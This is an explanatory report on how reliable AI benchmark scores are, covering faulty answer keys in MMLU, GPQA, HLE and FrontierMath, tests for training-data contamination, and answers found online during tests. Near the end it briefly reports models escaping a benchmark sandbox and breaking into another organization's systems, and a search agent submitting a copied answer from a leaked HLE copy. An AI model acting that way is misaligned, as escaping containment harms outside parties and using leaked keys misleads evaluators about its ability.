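Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with tools, so about a quarter of its answers did not match the key. In some of those cases the key was probably wrong. To find out how often keys are wrong, auditors ask experts to solve the questions again, or they compare the keys with published research. Estimates of the share of faulty questions range from about 6% on MMLU to 42% on the first version of FrontierMath. These estimates are hard to compare because the audits used different reviewers and different rules for calling a question faulty.

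### MMLU and GPQA Diamond

The best-known audit of MMLU is *Are We Done with MMLU?* by Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025). Annotators checked 5,700 questions by hand, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. A question counted as faulty if its wording or options were unclear, if it had no correct option or more than one, or if the key marked the wrong option as correct. Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty and published the checked questions as MMLU-Redux.

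MMLU's errors are spread unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, so a virologist with perfect knowledge of the subject might score as low as 43%. The sample had only 100 questions, so the error rate could be off by about 10 points either way, but virology is clearly much worse than the average subject. MMLU's overall score can therefore be fairly reliable even though its virology score means very little.

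Epoch AI examined the GPQA Diamond questions that models tend to miss and concluded that at least 90% of the exam is valid. LabIndex, a website that tracks benchmarks, reports Epoch's estimate that about 8% of the questions, or 16 of the 198, may be invalid.

Checking only the questions that models miss saves a lot of work. When a strong model and the expert who wrote the key independently reach the same answer, that answer is probably right. But auditors who use this method won't find wrong keys that models match, either by luck, which is fairly likely with four options, or because the models share the writer's misconception.

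### How filtering concentrates errors

HLE's filter favored questions with wrong keys, because models that gave the true answer counted as having failed them.

Suppose that 5% of the draft questions have wrong keys, and that the models solve 80% of the sound questions but match only 2% of the wrong keys. If every question on which the models match the key is removed, about 20% of the remaining questions have wrong keys.

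In general, if models solve a share s of the sound questions and match a share m of the wrong keys, the filter multiplies the odds that a key is wrong by

(1 − m) / (1 − s)

In the example this factor is 0.98 / 0.20, or 4.9, but it grows quickly as models improve. If the models solve 95% of the sound questions, it is nearly 20, and about half of the surviving questions have wrong keys. Anyone filtering a new exam with the models of late 2026 would therefore have to start with far fewer errors or check the keys much more carefully than HLE's reviewers did.

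MMLU had no such filter and has a lower published error rate than HLE, which fits this account. But HLE's questions are also harder to write and check, which would raise its error rate even without a filter.

### The dispute over HLE's biology and chemistry questions

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of 321 text-only HLE questions in chemistry and biology. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, human reviewers and AI tools counted an answer as wrong if peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted it. FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the answers were wrong, with a 95% margin of plus or minus 3.7 points. That margin looks too narrow, since the usual formula gives 5 points for 321 questions. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions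 called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

One disputed exam question is how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse interprets the US pharmacy standard as applying the one-hour limit only to vials and requiring an ampule's contents to be used immediately, and an independent expert agreed. If they are right, a model that gave the correct answer would be marked wrong.

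Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that it may be too reactive to count as noble, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that gave the more natural answer, radon, would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter.

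A third case, a question about what adult snakeflies (a group of predatory insects) have been recorded eating, is less clear. The keyed answer is nectar, but FutureHouse found no good source for it. A study of the stomach contents of snakeflies and their relatives had found aphids and occasionally pollen. However, most of the other multiple-choice options involve plants or insects from New Zealand, where snakeflies don't live, which leaves nectar and fungus. A careful test-taker could reasonably choose nectar even if the evidence for it is thin.

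HLE's makers responded in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* with their own review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several experts reviewed each question, and its author had a chance to reply. The experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25% if a single objection had been enough to reject an answer.

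More than a quarter of the questions that drew an objection passed the full review. The makers say that in several cases one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer.

The makers' 25% is close to FutureHouse's 29%, given the margin of error. They therefore seem to agree on roughly how often an expert objects to an answer, and to disagree mainly about how many of those objections are correct.

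The makers' procedure is better at removing mistaken objections, but it probably also leaves some wrong keys in place. Authors have a reason to defend their own questions, and a reviewer may defer to an author who knows more about a narrow topic. FutureHouse's rule can count correct keys as wrong, because published papers can be mistaken or deal with slightly different conditions. The true error rate for these subjects is probably between 18% and 29%.

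Biology, medicine and chemistry make up only 18% of HLE, so even at FutureHouse's rate, errors in these subjects would affect only about 5% of the exam. The makers estimate a rate of 15.4% across all subjects. If that estimate rests on a single sample of 200 questions, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 20% because of sampling error. The makers consider this level of disagreement normal for well-known benchmarks.

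### HLE-Verified

In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, attempted to check all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. They sorted the questions into three groups:

- 668 questions (27%) that they accepted without changes
- 1,143 questions (46%) that they revised and then accepted
- 689 questions (28%) that they left unchanged and labeled uncertain

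In the first stage, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written explanation separately. Several frontier models also tried each question eight times, and a judge model compared their answers with the key. If strong models consistently failed a question, experts could examine it again, but agreement among the models did not count as proof that an answer was right. Alibaba's own reviewers then accepted a question only if they had positive evidence that both the question and its answer were sound.

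The second stage dealt with questions that seemed faulty but fixable. Two teams of experts, mostly researchers at master's or doctoral level, independently proposed corrections, first to the question, then to the solution and finally to the answer. Models could suggest further corrections. Alibaba's reviewers chose among the proposals or combined them, aiming to change as little as possible and to keep the question's original purpose. If they couldn't settle on a reliable version, the question went into the uncertain group.

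One clear correction concerns a mathematics question whose answer is a formula in n, the number of dimensions of a space. Direct calculation shows that the original formula is wrong even for small values of n. The corrected formula is n(n + 1)/2.

A correction in computer science is more debatable. The question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose the next words and a target model accept or reject them. Test-takers must say how often the target should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips carry out the two models' calculations in different ways and produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. But an engineer who has run this test might defend the original answer, and HLE's makers deliberately included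 questions based on practical experience.

Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the original and corrected versions, using text-only questions and giving the models five attempts at each. In the table, "edited questions" are those where they changed the question or the answer.

| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Gain | Edited questions, original version | Edited questions, corrected version |
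|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.42% | 48.2% | 7.78 | 18.99% | 48.93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.95% | 46.8% | 7.85 | 20.03% | 50.16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.35% | 43.3% | 9.95 | 14.44% | 52.48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.00% | 38.8% | 8.80 | 14.20% | 48.16% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.00% | 38.2% | 8.20 | 14.20% | 48.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.90% | 36.4% | 11.50 | 7.87% | 47.45% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.94% | 29.0% | 9.06 | 8.25% | 43.07% |

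The corrections raised every model's score by about 8 to 12 points and broke one tie, but otherwise left the order of the seven models unchanged. Some gaps changed, with Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrinking from 7 points to 5. Calibration error also fell, because confident, correct answers were no longer marked wrong.

#### How many questions had faults that affected scores

Only 668 questions were accepted, but the other 73% of HLE is not all wrong. About half of the questions that failed the first stage had fully valid answers, and many needed changes only to the written explanation, which does not affect scores.

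The table allows an estimate of how many questions had faults that mattered. Only the edited questions changed, so the gain on the whole exam should equal the gain on those questions multiplied by their share of the exam. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the edited questions, which implies that about 26% of the questions were edited. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models.

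The table's figures give 24% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking and 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2, probably because the table contains small mistakes. The paper's text reports slightly different gains for these models, which imply 26% and 27%. The table also lists identical original scores, to two decimal places, for Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer in about 26% of the text-only items. If the same share applies to items with images, that would be about 650 of all 2,500, which would mean that nearly 500 of the 1,143 revisions affected only the explanation.

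The share of wrong keys could be lower than 26%, because some edits only fixed notation, which was by far the most common fault in the wording of the computer science questions. It could also be higher, because some of the 689 uncertain questions probably have wrong keys that nobody has corrected. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. In engineering, the humanities and the miscellaneous category, roughly three-quarters of the questions that failed the first stage remained uncertain, mostly because they were hard to verify.

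#### Why the corrected questions look easy

The models scored higher on the corrected questions than on those Zhai and colleagues left unchanged. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the corrected questions but, by the same arithmetic, about 24% on the unchanged ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 49% and 48%, respectively. The gap between the two models was therefore 24 points on the unchanged questions and 6 on the corrected ones.

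HLE's filter could produce this pattern. It rejected questions when the models' answers matched the key, so an easy question could get into the exam only if its key was wrong. Once someone corrects the key, weaker models can solve the question too.

A less reassuring explanation is that the new answers may be biased towards what models tend to say, because models helped find the faults and propose the corrections. If several models confidently gave the same wrong answer, a reviewer under time pressure might have accepted it as a correction. That would also raise every model's score and shrink the gaps between them, so the scores alone can't show how often it happened. Independent experts could measure this by solving a sample of the edited questions without seeing any model's answer.

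Alibaba also has an interest in the results, since its models are in the ranking. The scores show no sign of favoritism. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, less than four of the other six models did, and fell from a tie for fourth to fifth. The paper lists another Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-Plus, among the models tested but leaves it out of the table of scores.

### FrontierMath's higher error rate

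FrontierMath's history suggests that small-sample audits can badly underestimate errors. Its original review put the error rate at about 1 in 20, while Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* gives the earlier estimates as 7% to 10%. The AI-assisted review of 2026 led to the correction or removal of 42% of the problems.

These figures aren't fully comparable, because the 42% may include milder faults. But Epoch AI first flagged a third of the problems for fatal errors, and even that share is several times the earlier estimates.

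Filtering questions against models doesn't seem to be the main cause of the errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrections and 5 removals in the first three tiers, together 43% of the original 300 problems. Tier 4, whose writers earned money for problems that OpenAI's o4-mini failed, had 12 corrections and 7 removals, or 38% of 50. If rewarding writers for defeating a model had been the main source of errors, Tier 4 should have had a clearly higher error rate. More likely, problems that take days to solve are hard to write without mistakes and just as hard to check.

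The student auditors behind HLE's 15.4% error estimate had to solve the questions themselves, which is a more demanding check than a quick read-through. The estimate could still be too low if they missed subtle errors in specialties they didn't know well.

### Estimating the noise ceilings

If a share e of the keys is wrong, and a fully competent test-taker matches a share m of those keys anyway, the highest score that person can expect is

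1 − e(1 − m)

The ceilings in the table come from this formula with m set to zero, which assumes that no competent answer matches a faulty key. This makes them slightly too low, especially on multiple-choice exams.

| Exam | Source of the estimate | Faulty questions | Rough ceiling | Best recent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Gema and colleagues | 6.5% | 93.5% | Over 90% |
| GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI | 8% | 92% | 96.3% |
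| HLE, all subjects | The exam's makers | 15.4% | 84.6% | 61.4% without tools, 74.2% with tools |
| HLE, text-only | Edits by Zhai and colleagues | About 26% | 74% | 61.4% without tools |
| HLE, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse | 29% | 71% | – |
| HLE, biology, chemistry and health | The exam's makers | 18% | 82% | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original version | Epoch AI | 38% | 62% | 38% |

On MMLU, leading models are so close to the ceiling that small differences between them are mostly noise.

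FrontierMath's revised Tier 4 has no published error rate, but GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% is good evidence that few errors remain. The answers are almost impossible to guess, so when a model's answer matches the key, the key is almost certainly right, unless the model had already seen it. OpenAI had access to many of the original solutions, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

The 74% ceiling for HLE is probably too low. Before the corrections, the best models matched the original key on about 20% of the edited questions, partly because some edits only fixed notation. Setting m to 0.2 raises the ceiling to 79%. Wrong keys among the uncertain questions would lower it. Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% with tools suggests the ceiling isn't much lower than that, unless the model found leaked answers. A ceiling of about 75% to 85% therefore seems reasonable.

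Without tools, the best models still score well below that range, so HLE can measure further progress. With tools, there is much less room for improvement. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong and Claude Fable 5.2 matched none of them, it answered about 88% of the remaining questions correctly (74.2 / 84.6). Wrong keys would then account for about three-fifths of the marks it lost, though the margin of error on the 15.4% means the share could be anywhere from two-fifths to four-fifths.

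GPQA Diamond is the only exam in the table on which the best score is above the estimated ceiling. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, so the model missed only about 7 of the 198 questions. If 16 questions are invalid, it matched the key on at least 8 or 9 of them, while blind guessing would match only about 4.

Epoch may have overestimated the number of invalid questions, since it said only that they "may be" invalid. Some questions may be ambiguous rather than wrong, and a capable model can often tell which answer the writer intended. The model may also have seen the questions and their keys before the test, and learned the wrong answers along with the right ones.

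## Tests for contamination

A leaked question raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have missed it. Suppose a model would answer a share a of an exam correctly without any leak, a share f of the questions has leaked, and the model remembers the answers to a share m of those. If the leaked questions are as hard as the rest, its expected score is

a + fm(1 − a)

If half the questions leak, a model that memorizes all their answers gains 30 points if it would otherwise have scored 40%, but only 5 if it would have scored 90%.

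Help with the answers can reach a model by four routes:

- The exam's questions and answers appear word for word in the training data.
- The training data contain paraphrases, translations or discussions of the questions.
- The developer trains the model on similar questions, such as those from other multiple-choice exams.
- The model finds the answers online during the test.

Training on similar questions isn't strictly contamination, because the model never sees the exam itself, but it can distort comparisons in much the same way. NIST also distinguishes answers a model finds during the test from leaks into training data, because a model can look up the answers to an exam published after its training ended.

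### Searching the training data

The oldest check looks for overlapping text. The developer cuts each question into short runs of words, searches the training data for each run, and removes any document that contains one. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and matching stretches of 50 characters for GPT-4. Shorter runs catch more copies but also flag more harmless text, such as a Wikipedia passage that a question quotes.

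Outsiders rarely have the training data, but they can search the public web, where much of it comes from. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) did this for six multiple-choice benchmarks, using a search engine and the index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It found between 1% and 47% of the questions online, depending on the benchmark. Models generally did much better on the questions that were online in two older tests of school science and common sense, but there was little difference on MMLU. Finding a question online doesn't prove that a model trained on it, let alone remembered it.

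Checks for text overlap also miss reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for these in the published training data of Olmo 3. They converted the exam questions and about 260 gigabytes of training text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when two texts have similar content. They then had a language model judge whether the closest matches posed the same task or supplied the key idea for solving it.

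They found such a duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming-contest site Codeforces. No single filter that developers have described removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed 11% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

These rates are probably much higher than they would be for a graduate-level exam. One MBPP problem, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles. But they found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, word for word in Olmo's training data, even though the Olmo team had filtered the data. The team has since fixed the error.

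Many benchmark makers add a long random code, often called a canary, to their files. The code appears nowhere else, so a developer can search for it and discard any document that contains it. Testers can also ask a finished model to complete the code. A model that succeeds has seen a document containing the code, though not necessarily the questions. The method fails when someone republishes the questions without the code. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found copies of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) from which people had removed it.

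### Looking for traces in the model's behavior

When the training data are secret, testers can only look for signs of exposure in the model itself. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes the hidden-option test, in which the tester removes one wrong option from a multiple-choice question, shows the model the rest, and asks it to supply the missing one. Knowing the subject doesn't help much, because most questions have many possible wrong answers. A model that often reproduces the missing option has therefore probably seen the original questions.

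Some options are easy to guess, though. If the other three are 10, 20 and 40, a model that has never seen the question might well guess 80. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a few correct guesses even on newly generated questions, and suggests that such patterns may explain them. The three models tested guessed correctly much more often on machine learning questions from MMLU-Pro, which could indicate exposure to those questions. The test doesn't detect a model that has learned a question and its answer but not the wrong options. It also can't be used on exact-answer questions, which make up three-quarters of HLE.

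Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, designed a test with a known rate of false alarms. It relies on the order of the questions in the published file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer it, whereas a model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. The simplest version has three steps:

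1. Join the questions into one long text in the published order, and compute the probability that the model assigns to it.
2. Shuffle the questions m times, and compute the probability of each shuffled text.
3. Count the number k of shuffled texts that the model finds more probable than the published one.

The p-value is (k + 1) / (m + 1), where m is the number of shuffles and k is the number that the model rates as more probable than the published order. It is roughly the chance of a result this strong if the model had never seen the file. With 100 shuffles, it can't fall below 1/101, or about 0.01. Stronger evidence would take a huge number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also split the file into 50 sections, shuffled the questions within each, and tested whether the published order was more probable than the shuffled ones on average across the sections.

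To check the method, the researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least 10 times and none of the three that appeared once. In further experiments, detection began at about four copies.

They then tested several open models and found little sign of widespread verbatim leaks. The p-values for MMLU were 0.014 for Llama 2 and 0.011 for Mistral 7B, which may indicate mild exposure. They don't count this as proof, because at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files seem to have a meaningful order. Large audits also produce false alarms. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* applied the order test to 14 models and four benchmarks with a threshold of 0.05, so chance alone would flag about three of the 56 model-benchmark pairs.

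The order test can't detect paraphrases or questions that appear one at a time in scattered documents. It also requires the probability that a model assigns to a text, which many companies don't reveal.

Other detectors use the fact that models tend to be more confident about text they trained on. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detectors on two small open models that were deliberately contaminated. The researchers trained the models on half the questions from six exams, including GPQA, with worked solutions from a stronger model. This raised GPQA scores by 4 to 11 points compared with the same training without the leaked questions. If the gain came only from remembered answers, the models remembered about an eighth to a third of the answers they would otherwise have missed.

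For one of the two models, the best detector at first scored a leaked question higher than an unleaked one 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Every detector did worse after a short period of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use to make reasoning models. When the leak instead came in the final training step of a model that could already reason, almost all the detectors did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it had not seen, which left little difference to detect. A clean result from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a current frontier model has not seen the test questions.

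### Fresh questions of matched difficulty

Testers can write new questions that are as hard as the old ones instead of searching for traces of contamination. A model that does clearly worse on the new questions has probably seen the old ones.

The best-known experiment of this kind used GSM8k, a set of school word problems from 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced a matching set of 1,205 problems called GSM1k. Human writers saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps. Another person then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Finally, the team dropped problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, because large numbers make problems harder for models.

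Three checks suggested that the match was good:

- When people had to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 22% of the time, barely more often than the 20% expected from guessing.
- Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones.
- Two early models that could not have seen GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

The largest drops from GSM8k to GSM1k were about 8 points, clearly more than the 3 or 4 points that chance can produce with sets of this size. Almost every version of Phi and Mistral, whatever its size, did worse on the new problems, while GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8k, which suggests that they had memorized some of it. But they could still solve problems they had never seen. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower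 on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

The frontier models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been able to solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favor the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and they doubt that the company cleaned the data for its largest model alone. A model without a gap may therefore still have seen the questions. Comparing scores on matched questions also can't detect training on similar questions, which would raise both scores.

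Matched questions are much harder to write for a graduate-level exam. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead built *MMLU-CF*, a substitute for MMLU. They collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 websites, selected 20,000, and altered them so that having memorized the originals would help a model less. They published half and kept the other half private.

GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the private half of MMLU-CF. The drop of almost 15 points doesn't measure contamination, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose harder questions for MMLU-CF. They used GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 9 and centered their selection on 6. GPT-4o rated nearly a third of MMLU's questions below 4.

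Differences between models are more informative. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B scored almost the same on MMLU, 82.0% and 82.3%, but 68.9% and 63.7% on MMLU-CF. The 5-point difference on MMLU-CF has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. Exposure to MMLU might have raised Qwen2's score on it by a few points, or Llama 3 might cope better with harder questions.

The published half of MMLU-CF can help detect contamination. When the benchmark was new, each model's scores on the two halves were within about a point of each other, so a much larger gap for a later model would suggest a leak.

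### What a controlled leak adds

Singh (2026, *LeakScale*) measured the effect of a leak using tasks that no model could solve by ability alone. Each of the 2,048 database and Python tasks had four options, and the right one depended on an arbitrary fact Singh invented. Singh trained two copies of each model, gave each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies on the same task.

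The copy that had seen the fact scored 3 to 11 points higher, from a baseline of 25%, the level of guessing. Rewording the tasks barely reduced the gain. The size of the gain depends on the model, the task and the training method, so no standard correction can be subtracted from a published score.

Training on paraphrased benchmark questions can also raise scores on questions that never leaked. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items were reworded benchmark questions, and trained three small models on reworded MuSR puzzles at that rate. The models' scores rose by 10 to 11 points on other MuSR puzzles that had no duplicate in the training data. In related experiments, scores on similar benchmarks mostly stayed flat, so the models seem to have learned the style of a benchmark more than a general skill. But the comparison for MuSR was weak, because Olmo 3 scored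 close to guessing on the other benchmark, which might have hidden a real gain. The rate of 4 in 10,000 also can't have come from MuSR, since Olmo's data contained no duplicates of its puzzles.

### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) argues that scores can mislead even when no question has leaked. Some developers add exam-like questions to the training data, and others choose their data by checking which mixture gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard both practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. But if one model has been trained for an exam and another hasn't, the difference in their scores partly reflects that training.

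Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chatbots. For the same amount of training compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than earlier ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8k. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8k. Both gaps shrank to about half a point. The older models gained much more from this training, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

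A second experiment suggests that newer models benefit from practice rather than memorized questions. On ARC and HellaSwag, the tests of school science and common sense, testers usually check which full answer the model assigns the highest probability. Older and newer models did equally well this way, but the newer ones did better when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats.

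The argument is more convincing for MMLU than for GSM8k. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the exam format, so equal scores afterwards don't show that the newer models' lead was superficial. The remedy also requires access to the models, so outsiders can't apply it to most frontier models. Still, some of the progress that Ho and colleagues credited to better methods may come from practice on exam-like questions.

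### Answers found during the test

Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested three search agents from Perplexity in 2025 and recorded every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a copy of the exam from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of HLE's questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA's. In one case, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE, and submitted the copied answer instead.

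The contaminated questions might have been easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the drop would change a whole HLE score by only about half a point (0.034 × 15).

The true effect was probably larger, because the check didn't cover any other websites. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages published before each exam's release, HLE scores fell, most visibly for the strongest agent. But they stayed well above the scores without search, so much of the benefit came from ordinary research. On GPQA, searching made almost no difference.

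Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks beyond Hugging Face and used a language model to judge whether a retrieved page revealed the answer. They concluded that leaks raised scores by up to 4% on a biomedical subset of HLE. That figure seems to come from comparing Tongyi DeepResearch's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) with its score on the 77 for which no suspicious link appeared in its search results (20.8%). This comparison is valid only if both groups are equally hard, and the margin of error on the second score is about 9 points. The agent retrieved an explicit answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points.

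Questions from older exams are much more likely to be online with their answers. The agent could find answers online to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from medical entrance exams. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam.

### How well the protections work

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that a private test set stops only one of five kinds of leak. A private set keeps the exam's own questions, reworded or not, out of the training data. A model can still learn the source material behind a question, learn of a later discovery that settles it, practice on questions of the same type, or get the answers during the test.

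This is a little too pessimistic for an exam. A private set that stays off the web also protects against ordinary searches. Reading the papers behind a question is a legitimate way to prepare for a test of knowledge. Angulo and colleagues themselves count prior access as contamination only when it lets a model bypass the ability the test is meant to measure.

Private sets have other weaknesses. To test a company's model, evaluators usually have to send the questions to the company's servers. Zhang and colleagues didn't expect companies to train on GSM1k, but they held back some extra problems in case it leaked. One developer may also have access to a set that is closed to everyone else, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. And outsiders can't check a private set's answer key for errors.

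Phan and colleagues kept a private set of HLE questions to measure how far models had overfitted to the public ones. But the exam's leaderboard doesn't include scores on the private set, so readers can't compare the two, which would be the most direct check for contamination.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private test sets in its Intelligence Index to 40%. Since October, private test sets and tests with held-out answers have made up 60% of the index. Two agentic tests, one of coding and one of office work, account for half of that 60%. Holding back only the answers gives weaker protection than hiding the questions, because a developer can hire experts to solve questions it can see.

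Questions written after a model's training data ends can't have leaked into that data. This protection lasts only until developers train the next model, and it doesn't stop a model from looking up answers online. Each new batch may also be easier or harder than the last, which makes scores hard to compare over time. Replacing individual questions causes the same problem, as in HLE-Rolling, where harder questions replaced easy ones.

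Cutting off internet access is the main defense against models finding answers during a test, but it also removes a tool they would normally have. Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their closed environment and broke into another organization's systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

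### How much of the rise contamination could explain

The best score on GPQA Diamond rose by 57 points between 2023 and 2026, and the best score on HLE without tools rose by about 53. Training small models on half of GPQA added at most 11 points, and the largest gap on GSM1k was about 8 points. Leaks of that size would explain no more than a fifth of the rise.

HLE's wrong answer keys provide some evidence against a heavier leak, which could explain more. A model that had memorized the exam would reproduce the wrong answers too. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues edited, the three best models they tested matched the original key at most about 20% of the time. Some of those matches were on questions where the edits only fixed notation, so these models had probably memorized well under a fifth of the answers, though newer models may have memorized more.

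Scores have also risen quickly on the physics test CritPt, whose answers are private. The best score was 17.7% in April 2026, and by October it was 72% on the hard questions of a revised version. The revision and a tool for running code may account for some of that gain, but leaked answers are an unlikely cause.

Leaked questions and answers therefore probably account for fewer than 10 of the 50-odd points that the best models have gained on each exam. Training on similar questions may account for more, but nobody has measured its effect on the frontier models of 2026. Even a small leak can change which model ranks first, since Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by only 4 points on HLE-Diamond.

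## Experiments that change the format or wording of a question

A model that understands a question should still answer it correctly when someone rewords it, shuffles its options or changes an unimportant detail. Researchers test this by altering exam questions and comparing a model's scores on the two versions. A lower score on the altered version may mean that the model relied on a shortcut or had memorized the original wording. But the alteration may also have made the question harder or invalid.

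### One question, three alterations

One MMLU-Pro question concerns 14 grams of nitrogen gas that double in volume in an idealized, reversible expansion at constant temperature. The test-taker must calculate the total change in entropy, a measure of how spread out energy is. Nine of the ten options are written like "2.3 J/K", and the tenth, the correct answer, is just "0". The gas gains 0.5 × 8.314 × ln 2, or 2.88 J/K, but its surroundings lose the same amount, so the total is zero.

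If a tester shows a model only the ten options, the model can pick "0" as the odd one out without knowing any physics, because the other nine have units.

When shown the question without the options, Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated about 2.89 J/K for the gas, left out the surroundings and got the question wrong. The options contain a hint, because 2.88 is not among them, which should prompt a careful test-taker to reread the question. A model that succeeds with the options and fails without them may therefore have lost a legitimate clue rather than a shortcut. Gemma 3 did not use the hint when it had the options, and chose the nearest number, 3.2.

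Finally, suppose the tester replaces "0" with "none of the other answers". A model that correctly calculates zero should choose this option. A model that makes Gemma's mistake should choose it too, because 2.88 isn't on the list either, so its wrong calculation would now earn a mark. The new option is also the only one without a unit, so the shortcut still works.

### Showing only the options

In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave four open models the answer options without the questions from MMLU and two older tests, one of school science and one of common sense. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model clearly beat the score from always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest lead was 33 points, for Llama 2 70B on the common-sense test, HellaSwag, where people had written the right answers and a model had written the wrong ones.

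Memorization did not seem to explain these results. Balepur and colleagues also gave the models each question with the right answer repeated as all four options. A model could then beat chance only by remembering the correct answer's letter, and the models rarely did.

Models that saw only the answer options could sometimes infer the missing question. When Llama 2 had to guess a school science question and then answer it, there were 43 cases where it wrote a sensible question and picked the right option. In 42% of those cases, its question had the same meaning as the original. Inferring the question takes some knowledge of the subject, so a high options-only score doesn't have to come from superficial cues.

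In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the options in a multiple-choice question can give away. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on different questions. One of the exams they used was SuperGPQA, which language models helped to expand from GPQA. GPQA's makers had taken explicit steps against answering from the options alone.

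| Exam | Blind guessing | Options only, after training | Options only, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
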